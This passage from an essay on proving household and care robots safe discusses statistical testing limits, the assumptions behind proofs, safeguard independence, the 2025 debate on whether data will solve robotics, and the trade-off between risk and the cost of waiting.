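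Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that engineers can collect about it. Household robots, for example, may not need failure rates as low as aviation's. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would need only about a year without a dangerous failure to show a rate below one such failure in a million hours.

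The claim that no feasible test is enough is therefore too strong for moderately rare failures. The problem remains before launch, because the residents bear a risk that nobody has measured until such a trial ends. Waymo's injury record is strong evidence of this kind, but the company collected it on public roads after launch.

### What a guarantee is worth

Sceptics reply that guarantees come with conditions of their own. A proof about a robot says that harm cannot happen if certain assumptions are true, so

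Chance of harm ≤ chance that an assumption fails + chance of harm while all assumptions hold

A proof can reduce the last term to zero but has no effect on the term before it. If the camera exceeds its assumed error limit in one hour out of 10,000, the proof cannot support a claimed failure rate below one in 10,000 per hour. The filter around π0.5 failed to prevent some collisions even though it was supported by a theorem.

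This objection is correct, so a proof about a robot is not enough to call it safe. A proof is still useful because it replaces one large question, whether the policy behaves well in every home, with several smaller ones. For example, engineers can test brakes on a bench thousands of times a day, and the results depend on the floor and the load but very little on which home the robot is in. The approach works least well for assumptions about learned perception, which designers can only sometimes avoid.

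Adding safeguards has a similar weakness. If the camera system misses one person in 1,000 and a backup sensor also misses one in 1,000, the two together miss one in a million only if their failures are independent. If just 1% of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the backup fail, such as thick steam in a bathroom, the combined rate is at least one in 100,000. Butler and Finelli made this point about programs written by separate teams. At very low failure rates, nobody can show by experiment that failures are independent, because the experiment would take as long as testing the whole system. Sensors that work on different physical principles are better than two cameras, but their makers still have to look for causes that could make both fail.

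Littlewood and Strigini raise a more awkward problem for the engineering side. Safety standards prescribe stricter working practices for more critical software, but in 2011 they found little hard evidence of how much those practices improved the software. Nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. In their summary, the aviation software standard of the time required a very low failure probability, acknowledged that nobody could prove it in practice, and then relied on another, insufficient method to certify the software.

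Robot makers can fairly ask why they should demonstrate what aircraft makers could not. One reason is that aviation now has a safety record, while robots near people do not yet have one. Aviation's record is good evidence that its methods work as a whole, though not of how much each method contributes. Littlewood and Strigini also don't accept the difficulty of demonstrating reliability as an excuse for existing practice. They want engineers to state how confident they are in each claim, and to prefer designs whose properties are easier to test and prove.

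### Four reasons for wanting more engineering

Several well-known critics of purely learned robots want more engineering, but for different reasons, and evidence against one reason often does not weaken the others.

Marcus and Davis (2019) argued in *In AI we trust?*, an extract from their book *Rebooting AI*, that laws and industry standards should require good engineering practice. They also held that machines with common sense would be more reliable than those that rely on statistics alone. According to InfoQ, they proposed giving AI programs a large body of knowledge about the world in symbolic form, some of it built in. In a passage quoted by getAbstract, they wrote that narrow AI systems "can't be trusted with anything that hasn't been precisely anticipated by their programmers". This is no longer entirely true. π0.5 had no safety goggles in its household data, and nobody programmed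 it to recognise them, yet it usually put such new objects in the drawer when told to. The demand for legally required engineering practice doesn't depend on that claim, and it has held up better than the rest of their position.

In Brooks's experience, a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after the first laboratory demonstration before it works 99.9% of the time at low cost, and ten more years for each further nine. By this rule, going from 99.9% to 99.9999% takes 30 years. Whether 99.9% is good enough depends partly on whether it applies to whole chores or single movements. A robot that does three chores a day and completes 99.9% of them fails about once a year, which most owners would accept for a chore like folding towels. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes about ten mistakes a day.

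Brooks bases his rule of thumb on a long career, not a data set, and learned policies have recently improved faster than that career would suggest. But most of the improvement so far has been below 90% reliability, the first nine. Pretraining cut Helix 2.5's failure rate roughly in half, from 92% to 44%, whereas each additional nine requires a tenfold cut. Home robots therefore have not yet provided a real test of the rule.

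Fisher (2025), a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, takes the strictest position in *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter*. He argues that robots should leave all critical decisions to symbolic components, such as explicit rules, whose decisions engineers can verify. His reason is that any case for the correctness of data-driven AI is probabilistic and usually depends on unknown data distributions.

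The proposal works well when the rule needs only simple measurements. "Stop if anything is within 50 centimetres" requires a distance sensor but no learned component. A rule against putting soft toys on hot stoves still depends on a learned component to recognise the toy. An engineer can verify that the rule always fires when that component labels an object a toy, but the label may be wrong. Fisher's division moves the uncertainty into perception without removing it. It is still an improvement, because investigators can find out after an accident whether the rule or the perception failed. But his general conclusion, that nobody can rely on data-driven AI in safety-critical areas, is hard to reconcile with Waymo's injury record, unless he means relying on it without other safeguards.

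Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, sees engineering as a practical, temporary way to make up for the shortage of robot data. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of contained about one year of data. He agrees that learned models will eventually surpass hand-designed methods. Until then, he wants companies to combine the two, so that robots become good enough to sell and can collect data while they work.

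Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages in warehouses. In four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data. They drop a package a few times an hour, and people then help. This shows that the approach can produce a working business, although Goldberg has a financial interest in the company. It provides little evidence about guarantees, because a dropped package seldom hurts anyone.

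Collecting 100,000 years of data is also more feasible than it sounds. At Ambi's rate of 5.5 years of data per year, it would take one company about 18,000 years and 1,000 companies about 18. Figure's app was collecting almost five years of video a day when the company announced the app. Those videos show people and contain no robot commands, and Goldberg did not expect anyone to extract precise movements from such video in the foreseeable future. But Helix 2.5 suggests that even imprecise information about human movement is already very useful.

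### The 2025 debate over data

Goldberg also moderated a debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025, on the motion that data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published it in *Science Robotics* as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. Three roboticists argued for data and three for models, meaning mathematical descriptions of how robots and objects behave. According to the commentary *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), the organisers assigned the sides and all six speakers personally favoured some mixture, so their statements are better read as the best case for each side than as settled convictions.

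Daniela Rus of MIT argued in favor of data, saying that physics provides clean models of controlled environments but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere. Nobody has equations, for example, for folding laundry in a stranger's home. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a two-armed robot from Russ Tedrake's team that learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As the team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers used to program by hand. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech added that data give a fragmented field a common foundation.

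*The age of empiricism in Physical AI*, an addendum to the debate, extends the case with three arguments. A robot can learn some common sense from examples, even though nobody can write common sense down as a formula. A wrong model can rule out the best solution before the search begins. People built sailing ships and steam engines long before they understood the science behind them.

Against the motion, Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland argued that real robot data are scarce while tasks vary endlessly, and that new information matters more than the quantity of data. Frank Park of Seoul National University argued that a system such as a driverless car can handle more than 99 percent of cases and still fail catastrophically in the rare ones that remain.

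When an audience member asked about safety, Goldberg recalled a demonstration in which a lightweight robot that used no learning shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor. He jokingly suggested repeating it the next year with a data-driven robot. The demonstration shows considerable confidence in the model-based controller, but one successful shave is not enough to estimate how often the robot would cut somebody.

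On balance, recent evidence supports the data side of the debate over what will make robots capable. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, by a roboticist who used to favour planning and separate modules, predicts that data will eventually solve robotics, though with modules that developers train together. Robots' successes in unfamiliar homes since the debate also support this view.

The motion did not address the separate question of whether anyone can *show* that a robot is safe. Even if Rus and Tedrake are entirely right, and a robot trained on enough data will fold laundry in any home, its makers will still have to show how rarely it hurts anyone. Kaelbling and her colleagues may be right about safety, but a robot with a proven speed limit may still be unable to fold a towel. Steam engines worked before anyone understood thermodynamics, but they are an awkward precedent for the data side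 because their boilers killed many people before engineers settled on rules for building them. Tedrake concluded that robotics will probably need both data and models, and that nobody yet knows which should lead.

### Lighter robots and the cost of waiting

An alternative to guaranteeing reliability is to build robots that cannot do much damage. If a robot's worst possible collision is a nudge, how often it errs hardly matters. Nobody asks for proof that a robot vacuum cleaner's navigation software is correct, because a 3.5 kg vacuum moving at 0.3 m/s has only about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy, thousands of times less than an 80 kg humanoid releases when it falls.

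This is a strong objection to demanding the same assurance from every robot. But low mass and low speed are themselves design limits that hold whatever the policy does, so the objection does not count against guarantees. These limits also cover only harm from impact. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a robot hands residents coffee and brings water for their pills. A light robot can scald someone as badly as a heavy one, and if it also fetched the pills, it could bring the wrong ones.

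The most serious moral objection is that residents of the same care home would suffer while regulators held robots back until someone proved them safe. The home's staff are exhausted and scarcely know the residents, and robots that carry laundry and restock cupboards give them time to care for people. Suppose a robot would prevent 20 falls a year in one home by fetching things that residents would otherwise get up for, but would itself cause two equally serious injuries. Each year of delay would then lead to 18 more injuries in that home.

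In such a case, nobody needs to show that the risk is anywhere near as low as one in a billion. If the robot completed a 100-day trial without an injury, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at about 11 injuries a year, still well below the 20 falls prevented. When the benefit is that large and certain, a modest trial can justify going ahead. Safety engineers accept this principle. The National Academies warn that setting tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation, and note that the Wright brothers accepted more danger than any passenger would today.

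But the Wright brothers were risking their own lives, whereas a resident with dementia may be unable to consent to a risk that a company chose. The benefit also needs to be measured as carefully as the harm, and the 20 prevented falls are an assumption until somebody counts them. A count of injuries can hide differences in severity, since one death would outweigh many bruises.

Littlewood and Strigini wrote that when the evidence falls short, society can set a less demanding requirement for a system, at least early in its working life, provided that people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and do not overstate the technical evidence. The lower requirement need not apply to every task at once. A care home could start with slow, wheeled robots that move laundry and supplies along the corridors, which would relieve the staff. It could wait to have robots bring residents coffee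 and medicines until the robots had worked around people long enough for their failure rate to be estimated.
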